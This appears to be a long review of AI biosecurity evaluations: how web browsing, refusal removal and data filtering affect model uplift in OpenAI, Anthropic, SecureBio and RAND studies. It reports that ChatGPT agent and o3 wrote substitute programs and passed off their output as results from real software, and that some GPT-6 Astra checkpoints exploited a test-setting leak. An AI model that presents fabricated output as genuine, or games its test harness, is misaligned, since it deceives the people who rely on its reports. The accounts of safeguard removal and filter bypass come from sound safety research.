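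In February, deep research had scored one point higher on ProtocolQA with browsing than without, and OpenAI took the small difference as a sign that contamination had little effect. That may well be right for deep research, but the o3 result shows that another browsing model could still gain from leaks on the same questions.

### ChatGPT agent: similar scores, a higher rating

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with Operator, an earlier OpenAI product that could click and type in a web browser. The agent could also run code and, with the user's permission, open files in services such as Google Drive. OpenAI repeated its main biology tests on it and found little improvement over o3.

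On the virology questions, a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent with browsing scored no higher than earlier models. On ProtocolQA it scored highest, but still below the median expert. On the tacit knowledge test, every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the score of experts at the 80th percentile, but none passed the 80% marker. Both ChatGPT agent and o3 with browsing scored above 20% in every category of the long-form questions.

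OpenAI still decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High. It reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that the new one was slightly better. Each recent improvement might look minor alone, but several together could put a model over the threshold. This reasoning keeps a developer from comparing each model only with the one before it and never finding a difference large enough to act on. It also means that the decision did not depend on any single test score, so the rating cannot show how much browsing contributed.

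The strongest evidence about browsing came from SecureBio. Eight of its staff tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent through the ordinary ChatGPT website. They picked questions from their existing tests that o3 usually got wrong, to see whether the agent could answer any that o3 could not. They also included control questions that o3 always answered correctly.

| SecureBio test | Questions used | Result |
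|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15 hard, 10 control | Answered the control questions and failed the hard ones, as o3 did |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 5 hard, 5 control | Below o3, after an apparent change to the product |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 5 hard, 5 control | Below o3, after an apparent change to the product |
| World-Class Biology | 10 that depend on literature searches | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |

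World-Class Biology is a very difficult test that SecureBio designed to measure expertise few scientists have. SecureBio built it from scenarios and experiments contributed by highly experienced biologists. The ten questions it chose for ChatGPT agent relied mainly on a thorough literature search. The necessary information was either in a single publication or spread across a specific set of publications.

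These results are consistent with those from LitQA2 and the chemistry tests. Browsing did not improve performance on hard virology troubleshooting, where the answer is rarely published, but it helped when someone had published the answer in an obscure place. More generally, SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that benefit little from retrieving and analysing several sources, and better on tasks that benefit more.

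Ten questions are very few, however. If ChatGPT agent were no better than o3 and had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would still get four or more right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also selected questions on which o3 had done badly in earlier runs. Some of those poor results were probably bad luck, so o3 might do a little better if it tried the same ten again. SecureBio was also comparing two different systems. OpenAI's account does not specify whether o3 could search during its ten runs, and there was no closed-book version of ChatGPT agent. The result is therefore good evidence that the new product was better at this kind of question, but only indirect evidence that browsing was the reason.

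The two disappointing rows in the middle of the table reflect an apparent change in ChatGPT agent's behaviour during SecureBio's testing. The model stopped carrying out long sequences of searches and calculations and began answering after a single step of reasoning that usually lasted about 15 seconds, which lowered its scores. An evaluator who saw only those results might have concluded that browsing does not help with molecular biology, even though the model had hardly browsed.

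SecureBio later ran all of World-Class Biology on several models. GPT-5 scored 47.6%, o3 scored 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 37.4%. o3 scored much lower on the ten selected questions, at 15%, because of how SecureBio chose them. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 67.6% and GPT-6 Astra 61.6%, excluding questions they refused. World-Class Biology also contains other kinds of questions, so these totals do not show whether the newer models have become better at finding obscure papers or simply know more.

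### What the experts said about obscure papers and novices

Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours probing ChatGPT agent. They reported that it gave accurate citations and web addresses more often than earlier models, which made information in obscure publications easier to reach. They could also combine several requests, such as background reading and experimental design, in one conversation.

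Accurate citations matter because earlier chatbots often invented them, and someone without scientific training may waste days looking for a paper that doesn't exist. A correct link lets that person check the source, which the model has already picked out from the rest of the literature. A novice might never have learned that the paper existed, even though it was in principle available.

Colleagues of the same virologists saw ChatGPT agent fail to install a piece of biological design software during one task. It then wrote substitute programs and presented their output as if it had come from the real software. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

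OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use a helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, they rated it at the level of a specialist for answering questions, finding information and troubleshooting. It did worse when it had to operate software or carry out a sequence of actions, partly because of technical faults and incomplete responses.

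The experts expected the largest benefits to go to graduate students and researchers moving into a new field, who already have laboratory experience and some judgement. ChatGPT agent could reduce days of reading to minutes for these users. Less experienced users would still need practical skills, and the agent made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a partly trained person. The experts were most concerned about a novice with enough money and patience to keep going.

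These ratings reflect the help a real person would receive better than a question set does, but they are still opinions about uplift. Nobody compared novices using ChatGPT agent with novices using only the web. Specialists may also be poor judges of what a beginner can do with an answer, because they notice and correct errors the beginner would follow.

Signature Science's experts found that ChatGPT agent could summarise published work on new threats effectively but offered no significant help, beyond existing resources, in designing feasible ones. Fortune's coverage of the launch (2025) quoted a much stronger view, that the idea of models providing only what a search could find "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". OpenAI's published scores don't test this claim, because none of them compares a person using a model with a person using a search engine.

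### Outside criticism of OpenAI's assessment

AI Lab Watch (2025), a blog that reviews AI companies' safety evaluations, criticised OpenAI's assessment in *ChatGPT Agent* the week after the launch. It agreed that the model might be able to help novices, but argued that OpenAI had not ruled this out for earlier models either. It said OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 fell short of meaningful uplift despite its virology results. The review also called OpenAI's methods for drawing out the model's full abilities "dubious" and complained that OpenAI had not made clear which results would worry it. It still considered the assessment similar in quality to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than all other AI companies'.

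The point about o3 is persuasive because OpenAI described its earlier models as on the cusp of High, and o3 with browsing scored about as well as ChatGPT agent on most tests. If the precautionary argument justified the decision on ChatGPT agent in July, OpenAI could have applied it to o3 in April. The change in ChatGPT agent's behaviour during SecureBio's testing gives some support to the complaint that testing didn't fully draw out its abilities, since at least two sets of results understated what the product could do when it worked properly.

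OpenAI's later system cards partly address the complaint about interpretation by giving an indicative threshold for each test and reporting how many thresholds a model passes. Readers can now see which results OpenAI considers important, but it is still hard to tell why passing three out of four thresholds should correspond to meaningful help for a novice.

### Browsing in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's 2026 cards are less clear about browsing in the question tests. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes the questions, experts and thresholds for all four High-level tests but does not state whether the model could search. It also drops the earlier explanation of blocked websites and reviewed attempts from the ProtocolQA entry. The same is true of the test descriptions in the August card for GPT-5.6, where OpenAI specifies a browser only for a separate protein-binding task.

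This makes progress on ProtocolQA difficult to interpret. GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released alongside updates to the Astra card in September 2026, scored 44.4%. Deep research had scored 27% closed-book in February 2025, and o3 had scored 43% with browsing before OpenAI removed more of the contamination. If GPT-6 Sol answered closed-book, models have learned much more about laboratory procedures since deep research. If it had browsing, it did only slightly better than o3's inflated score from a year and a half earlier. A line in the table on whether GPT-6 Sol had browsing would show which comparison is fair.

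OpenAI is more explicit about tools in its tests for the Critical level, where the model has to analyse data. It gives GPT-6 Astra web search for one protein task. Three newer tests use unpublished laboratory results, which the model could not find online. One of these concerns a well-studied human protein, so OpenAI gave the model the results for the best-known mutations and tested it only on others, about which there is less to look up.

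A leak can also come from the test software. In the older protein-binding task, the model had to choose among five candidates without being told how many were correct. OpenAI found that some versions of GPT-6 Astra from partway through training had worked out that only one was correct, because a setting in the software included the phrase "single_true". The final model still scored 0%, so the clue did not raise its result. OpenAI gave the leak as an important reason for retiring the test.

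Most participants in Anthropic's (2026) tests for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 with web search and research tools. Mythos 5.1 is the version without safeguards, and Fable 5.1 is the version for general use. Anthropic therefore tested the kind of system that a capable misuser would want, but the results cannot show how much of the help came from searching.

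Anthropic's scoring guide was meant to account for what people could find themselves. Experts rated the help they received from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant the model had supplied nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 1 meant a basic summary of published work, comparable to what a junior specialist could produce. The biology experts' median score was 2, which meant specific information that saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0.

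Under the guide, each expert has to imagine what a search would have returned, and experts who know the literature well may overestimate what other people would find. Anthropic had a similar problem in an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease. Five biologists worked with specialists in using language models, and seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Every team had the model, so Anthropic could not check the participants' judgement against a team that had only the web.

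## OpenAI's gpt-oss: browsing in a worst-case test of an open model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two language models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and use to run the models without OpenAI. Before the release, OpenAI trained a private copy of the larger model to search the web while working on biology problems, to estimate the most a misuser could get out of it. Browsing added about eight percentage points on one test and less than five on three others. The finished copy still scored below OpenAI's o3 model on all four.

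### Testing a model with tools its users could add

A company that runs a model on its own servers decides whether the model can search, and it can monitor requests and withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous. It loses that control once the model is on someone else's computer. Users can connect an open model to any search tool and train it further. If search helps the model, its closed-book score understates what people could do with it, even if the model is released without a browser.

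OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to browse by calling a search tool and opening pages, and it published basic software for doing so. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of an open model should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could make to it, including further training.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker is not a novice, but one capable group could modify the model and pass it on to people who could not have modified it themselves.

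OpenAI tested the model as released, a helpful-only copy, a copy with browsing, and a copy with browsing and extra biology training. It compared them with a helpful-only version of o3, which could also browse, and with three open models that could not. The table gives the percentage scores from the study's charts. The long-form questions are about creating biological threats, and OpenAI also used them to test deep research.

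| Model | Browsing | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | No | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Helpful-only copy | No | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Copy with browsing | Yes | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Copy with browsing and biology training | Yes | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
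| Kimi K2 | No | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | No | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, helpful-only | Yes | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert marker | | 80 | About 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The study's text puts the finished copy a point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but its chart and the model card both show o3 ahead. The two models are nearly level on that test and on the long-form questions, while o3 leads by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. Both models could browse, so web access does not explain these gaps. o3 was probably better at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment, although it may also have searched more skilfully.

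The finished copy outscored the other open models on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. On tacit knowledge it was only a point ahead of Kimi K2, and R1 and Qwen3 both beat it on the long-form questions. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. The comparison favours gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give the other open models a browser or train them further. Their worst-case scores are therefore likely to be higher than those measured, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion.

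OpenAI had two rough indications of what browsing would do for R1. One was Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that appears to run on R1. It scored 75.5% on the tacit knowledge test, about seven points above R1 without browsing and level with the finished copy of gpt-oss. Perplexity may have trained its version further, so search may not account for the whole difference.

The other came from SecureBio, which ran R1 with and without browsing on four of its own tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above R1 with browsing. According to OpenAI, SecureBio still found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3. OpenAI also warned that the software R1 used to browse had introduced some uncertainty. With a better search tool, R1 might have gained much more from browsing.

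### TroubleshootingBench

Even with blocked websites and checks for cheating, outside reviewers wanted stronger evidence that the ProtocolQA scores were sound. In response, OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that models could not find by searching.

Scientists with a doctorate and at least a year of laboratory experience submitted more than 100 procedures they had used themselves. For each procedure, they wrote three questions, each of which described the result of an imagined mistake in one step and asked what had gone wrong. The mistakes concern physical handling, which written instructions often leave vague. After the experts checked each other's work, OpenAI kept 52 procedures and their 156 questions. In the gpt-oss study, the models and the 12 experts answered one question per procedure, so their scores are based on 52 questions.

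A browser could still find papers about the same techniques, but on this test the copy with browsing scored less than a percentage point above the helpful-only copy, a difference of about half a question. There was plenty of room for improvement, since o3 scored 32.2% and the expert marker was 36.4%. The small difference would be expected if the missing knowledge is practical and unpublished, or if the model found useful papers but was too weak to apply them. Testing o3 without browsing would help distinguish these explanations, because o3 was better at the task.

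### How much of the gain came from browsing

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to fewer refusals and the browser. Readers can check this in the next table, which uses the charts to give the change in score, in percentage points, at each step from the released model to the finished copy.

| Step | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench | Average |
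|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | −1.0 | +62.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 | +14.6 |
| Adding browsing | +8.4 | +4.4 | +3.1 | +0.9 | +4.2 |
| Adding biology training | +0.3 | +4.6 | +2.6 | +1.1 | +2.2 |

The attribution is correct on average, but the whole benefit of removing refusals comes from the long-form questions, which the released model refused to answer. That 62.5-point rise reflects the model's willingness to answer much more than its knowledge. On the other three tests, browsing accounts for nearly all of the net improvement, and about two-thirds of its contribution comes from the tacit knowledge test. On ProtocolQA, the copy with browsing did slightly worse than the released model, because browsing recovered only part of what the helpful-only copy had lost.

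Wallace and colleagues wrote that they trained the model to browse because OpenAI's past work had shown that browsing "substantially improves" scores on biological risk tests. That description is generous for the deep research results, where the stated gains were one to four points. In the gpt-oss study, it fits the tacit knowledge test but not TroubleshootingBench, and the other two gains are modest. Even a gain of eight points is only about five questions on a 60-question test. The decimal places in the scores suggest that OpenAI averaged several runs, which would reduce the noise, but the result still depends on a small set of questions.

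It is unclear why gpt-oss gained twice as much on tacit knowledge as deep research had. The two had almost the same closed-book score on the tacit knowledge test, 67% for gpt-oss and 68% for deep research, so both had the same room to improve. This counts against the explanation that gpt-oss might have gained more because it is a smaller model and remembers fewer facts. It did show weaker recall on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where it answered 16.8% correctly without browsing, compared with 23.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Another possibility is that OpenAI's training made gpt-oss better at biology as well as at searching, in which case retrieval may account for only part of the eight-point gain. Running the trained copy with its browser switched off would show how much the web contributed.

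### Why the browser did little for hacking

In the same study, OpenAI directly measured how a model used its browser in cybersecurity. It trained another copy on capture-the-flag challenges with web access, but blocked sites that contained published solutions, any page containing the flag and, in most cases, any page that named the challenge. According to an automated classifier, the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing gave it information that helped it make progress in only 4%. If both figures are shares of all attempts, browsing helped in about 15% of the attempts in which the model tried to browse (4 ÷ 26).

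This supports OpenAI's earlier conclusion that leaked solutions explained most of deep research's apparent gain from browsing in hacking contests. Browsing helped little once the solutions were blocked. The model mostly failed in ways that no web page would fix, such as misjudging how long a command would take or abandoning a promising approach. A similar count for the biology tests would be valuable because it would show how often a page the model had read led it to the right answer.

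### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR read a description of the training data and an early draft, in which OpenAI had tried the method on o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

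METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because o3 had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests then in use, so a model that also passed ProtocolQA might have counted as High. METR asked for further checks on the test. An earlier version turned out to have overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. For a fair comparison with gpt-oss, it reran o3 with websites blocked, because contamination could otherwise have inflated o3's score and made the gap between the two models look wider.

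METR counted five of the six urgent recommendations, and eight of the 17 overall, as carried out. OpenAI only partly addressed the remaining urgent one, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. It replied that the rating is a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

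This omission weakens the study's main argument. OpenAI reasoned that the modified gpt-oss scored below o3, and that o3 was below High. But ChatGPT agent scored about as well as o3 on most of the same tests, and OpenAI had treated it as High less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release. Without the thresholds, an outsider cannot tell how far o3 was below High, or whether a better search tool would close the gap.

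METR was also less independent than an ordinary reviewer. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study. METR says its conclusions did not change.

The abstract of the 2025 study says the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 concludes instead that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The evidence consists mainly of comparisons with other models, so it supports this conclusion better than it supports any claim about the absolute level of danger. The comparisons also predate newer open models, such as GLM-5.2, which answer more than half of SecureBio's text-only virology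 questions correctly without a browser.

### Whether search restores what a developer filtered out

A developer can remove hazardous text from the training data so that the model never learns it, rather than teaching the model to refuse. OpenAI did this in part for gpt-oss, filtering out certain biosecurity material and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. If the filter had left a gap in the model's knowledge, browsing might have filled it.

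OpenAI's results show no sign of such a gap. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general capability and did not have its biology data halved. With refusals removed from both, the models performed similarly on biology. This is weak evidence about filtering, because the two models differed in other ways. A commenter on *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, an online post about the release, said that OpenAI had not disclosed how much data it removed or how sophisticated the filter was.

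In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) ran a much cleaner experiment, training models of the same size and design from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. They measured the effect with the biology part of WMDP, which they first had to correct because choosing the longest of the four options gives the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. Deep research's high scores on WMDP may therefore partly reflect skill at multiple-choice tests.

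The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without visible options, and their general abilities did not suffer. Their scores stayed low even after the researchers tried to teach them the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related scientific text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether a filtered model could use the missing knowledge if someone supplied it. They took 1,000 abstracts from biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered them closed-book and then "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. Given the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well.

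So a filter that withstands extensive retraining can fail when the prompt contains the right paragraph. A closed-book test is not enough for a developer planning to release a filtered model, because it leaves out information that any user with an internet connection can look up and add. The size of the retrieval gain could also mislead, since a filtered model may gain more from search than an unfiltered one simply because it starts with less knowledge, even if both reach the same score.

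However, the open-book test is close to the best case for retrieval. The researchers gave each model the exact passage it needed, so it did not have to search, choose between papers or notice that a source was wrong. In LABBench2, models scored lower when they had to find the paper themselves. The open-book questions also each asked for a fact in the abstract. Diagnosing a failed experiment may draw on thousands of papers that a filtered model has never read, and a search returns only a few at a time. The experiment shows that retrieval can restore individual facts, but it does not test whether retrieval can restore the judgement that a model may acquire by training on a whole literature.

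O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it deals with a chosen subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. But circuit breaking on its own quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. When the researchers combined further training with the open-book test, every model they tried answered well, including those with both filtering and circuit breaking.

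The earlier version, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), argues in a footnote that a model that depends on a search tool for hazardous information probably gives people little uplift, because they could use the search tool themselves. This argument is persuasive for the questions in the open-book test, which a non-expert could answer after reading one abstract. It is less persuasive for troubleshooting, where even the virologists who took VCT did badly with web access.

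According to another footnote in that version, the same weakness can be useful in a model that stays on its developer's servers. The user of an open model decides whether to give it hazardous papers, but a developer that hosts its model also controls the search tool, so it could withhold those papers from ordinary users and supply them to approved researchers.

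## The first internet-only groups: RAND, OpenAI and Meta in 2024

Three early trials that compared an AI group with an internet-only group appeared in 2024. OpenAI and the policy research organisation RAND each published one in January, and Meta published a third in July. All three reported no statistically significant benefit from AI.

These results are out of date because the models dated from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, reports that models substantially improved novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks. The early trials are still useful because they show how much an internet-only group adds to a study and how easily a trial can be too small to detect a real difference.

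### The 2023 exercises without a comparison group

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four. Each group spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4 and Bing, how someone might cause a pandemic, and then told the class what it had learned. From these accounts, Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make dangerous biology accessible to people with little or no laboratory training.

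They acknowledged that this was a qualitative exercise without detailed records, not a rigorous experiment. It also could not measure uplift. Every group had chatbots, and students could use search engines on their own devices, but no group worked with a search engine alone. A group that learned something alarming might therefore have learned it just as quickly without a chatbot.

A second exercise compared two chatbots but had no internet-only group. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants spent one to three hours putting openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The ordinary version refused almost all of the questions, while a version modified to remove refusals nearly always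 tried to help. Participants could also search the web for papers and other material that the chatbots could not supply.

The researchers then checked the conversations against a private list of information they considered necessary. Nobody obtained all of it, although one person came close. All but one participant found the modified version much more helpful. This comparison shows how much the refusals reduced the model's helpfulness, but not how much either version added to a search engine.

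Gopal and colleagues had further trained the modified model on a set of virology papers, but this did not appreciably improve its accuracy. The model still produced made-up facts and citations, and participants wasted considerable time on them. Training on a paper differs from retrieving it because the paper's text is not part of the model's input when it answers.

Critics soon objected to the missing comparison. *Propaganda or Science*, an online post, examined the biological evidence cited in a policy paper that argued against openly releasing some powerful models. It argues that, apart from statements by Anthropic, all of that evidence came from a single questionable experiment with no control group.

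Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the model explains complex material to non-experts and saves them from searching through many pages, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. They did not claim that it supplied information unavailable elsewhere. Their argument is plausible, but it concerns how much effort a model saves compared with searching, so it needs evidence from an internet-only group.

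### RAND's twelve teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial that included an internet-only group. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups and wrote plans for a biological attack. RAND suggested that each team include one strategist, one person with experience in biology and one who knew language models well.

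Three teams worked on each of four fictional scenarios. One had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random. It did not name the models, which were available in summer 2023, or specify whether either could search the web.

The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. All teams could use only English-language sources, and RAND prohibited printed material and the dark web, which requires special software to reach. The internet-only teams therefore had plenty of time to search most of the ordinary web, but they could not use every source a determined group might consult.

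Eight judges scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four specialised in biology and four in security, and each group scored the part of the plan it knew about. The judges first scored the plans separately. They then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and gave final scores. RAND combined the two parts into a viability score using the geometric mean:

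**viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)**

The geometric mean penalises unbalanced plans. A plan that scores 3 on both parts has a viability of 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 has the same ordinary average but a viability of 2.2. This penalty makes sense because a plan that fails on either part fails altogether.

| Viability score | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
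|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| **Average** | **3.52** | **3.64** | **2.96** |

Together, the eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time. No plan scored in the scale's satisfactory range.

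The conversations and interviews help explain why the models helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its teams went back to searching. One team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B answered more readily, but its teams had to check its answers, and one thought the checking might have cancelled out any benefit. The result therefore applies to two products with their safeguards on, and is weaker evidence about what the same models could have done without refusals.

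RAND also ran three extra teams, and their results suggest that a team's members mattered more than its tools. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models had access to a model and still produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. The third team, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, produced the best plan, with a score of 5.24. However, RAND attributed the team's biology score mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the model. The comparison was also slightly unfair because this team finished late. Only four judges scored its plan, and they did not hold the discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

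Teams differed so much that one unusual team could distort the comparison. Each scenario had only one internet-only team. The one in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it scored the lowest of the four internet-only teams. Both models appeared to help in that scenario, but possibly only because the teams using them were compared with a weak team.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the models then available, which is a stronger claim than their data can support. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote more carefully that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

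### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI tested more people for much less time. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts, all with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4.

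Participants worked alone on five written research tasks, each covering a different stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, which also supplied some of RAND's participants, wrote the tasks and the marking guides. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and only two people ran out of time. An outside specialist marked the answers without knowing who had used a model, and a second specialist checked the marks.

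The internet-only group could not use any AI, including the AI answers that Bing and Google had begun adding to search results. Someone using an ordinary search engine at the time might therefore have had slightly more help than this group. A supervisor watched the experts' screens to enforce the rule.

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| People in the internet-only group | 25 | 25 |
| People in the AI group | 25 | 25 |
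| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that did not refuse | Standard version |
| Average gain in accuracy, 10-point scale | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Average gain in completeness, 10-point scale | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Median time for all five tasks | 3.03 hours | 3.16 hours |

In its discussion, OpenAI gives these average gains without confidence intervals and reports that none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Having GPT-4 did not make people faster or make the tasks feel easier. On two of the five tasks, though, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts with only the internet.

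The gain in completeness may partly reflect writing habits. A model produces long, detailed answers, while a person working from web pages may find a detail and not write it down. In the accuracy scoring, someone who missed an early step received no credit for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, because the plan would already have failed. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a person who got everything right except one early step could therefore score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

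The students and experts used different versions of GPT-4, so the table is not good evidence that the model helps experts more than beginners. Students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around the standard version's safeguards. By one automated count, refusals or technical errors affected about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. OpenAI also warned that the students were older and more experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25.

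Neither version of GPT-4 could browse, because OpenAI had switched off all of the model's tools for security reasons. OpenAI listed this as a limitation, since browsing might have made the model noticeably more useful. The trial compared people who had only the internet with people who also had GPT-4 without browsing, so it could not measure any benefit from the model doing the searching itself.

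Participants with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per question on average, so the model replaced some of their searching. A few people in the AI group never used the model, and a few used nothing else, but OpenAI counted all of them in the AI group. This may understate how much the model could help someone who used it well, but it is the right choice for a randomised trial, because dropping the people who ignored the model would have left two groups that might have differed from the start.

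### The dispute over statistical significance

The disagreement about OpenAI's result concerns the correction. Researchers commonly call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If they make many comparisons, some will pass this test by luck. With *m* independent comparisons and no real effects:

**chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95^*m***

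OpenAI compared five outcomes on five tasks for two groups of people, which makes 50 comparisons. With a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 92% if the comparisons were independent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with all 50, each difference would need a p-value below 0.001. None of OpenAI's differences passed the corrected threshold, though OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

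Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the footnote contained the real result. He said the correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible relationships without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious hypothesis, that the model would make people more accurate, so it needed only one test. Marcus thought OpenAI had, probably unintentionally, made the risk look smaller than it was by correcting for comparisons that did not matter. He also argued that a study with 25 people in each group cannot prove that a model has no effect, with or without the correction.

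OpenAI had already answered much of the criticism in its study. It wrote that significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, but that missing a real danger may be far worse in a safety assessment. It concluded that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", not that the model had no effect, although it was unsure whether an increase of that size mattered. Marcus complained that OpenAI had not named its statistical test, but the appendix lists a one-sided t-test, which can detect only improvement, and a second method used as a check.

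Marcus was right that the headline result understated the evidence. A single test of total accuracy is the most direct way to check whether GPT-4 helped, and the correction made a positive result much harder to obtain. But the single test would be more convincing if OpenAI had chosen it as the main test before seeing the data, and OpenAI does not describe doing so. Without that choice, readers cannot know whether total accuracy stands out because it was the central question or because the result happened to look good. Marcus called for a larger study of experts with one test fixed in advance.

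Some of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this with five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks. If the AI group happened to include a few unusually able experts, they could have raised its results on every task, so the five results are not independent.

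Marcus also pointed to a task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that level, compared with one of the 25 without it, a risk ratio of 4. If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts would have succeeded anyway, at least four of those five would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. The result is a good reason to run a larger study, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 quadrupled the experts' chances of success.

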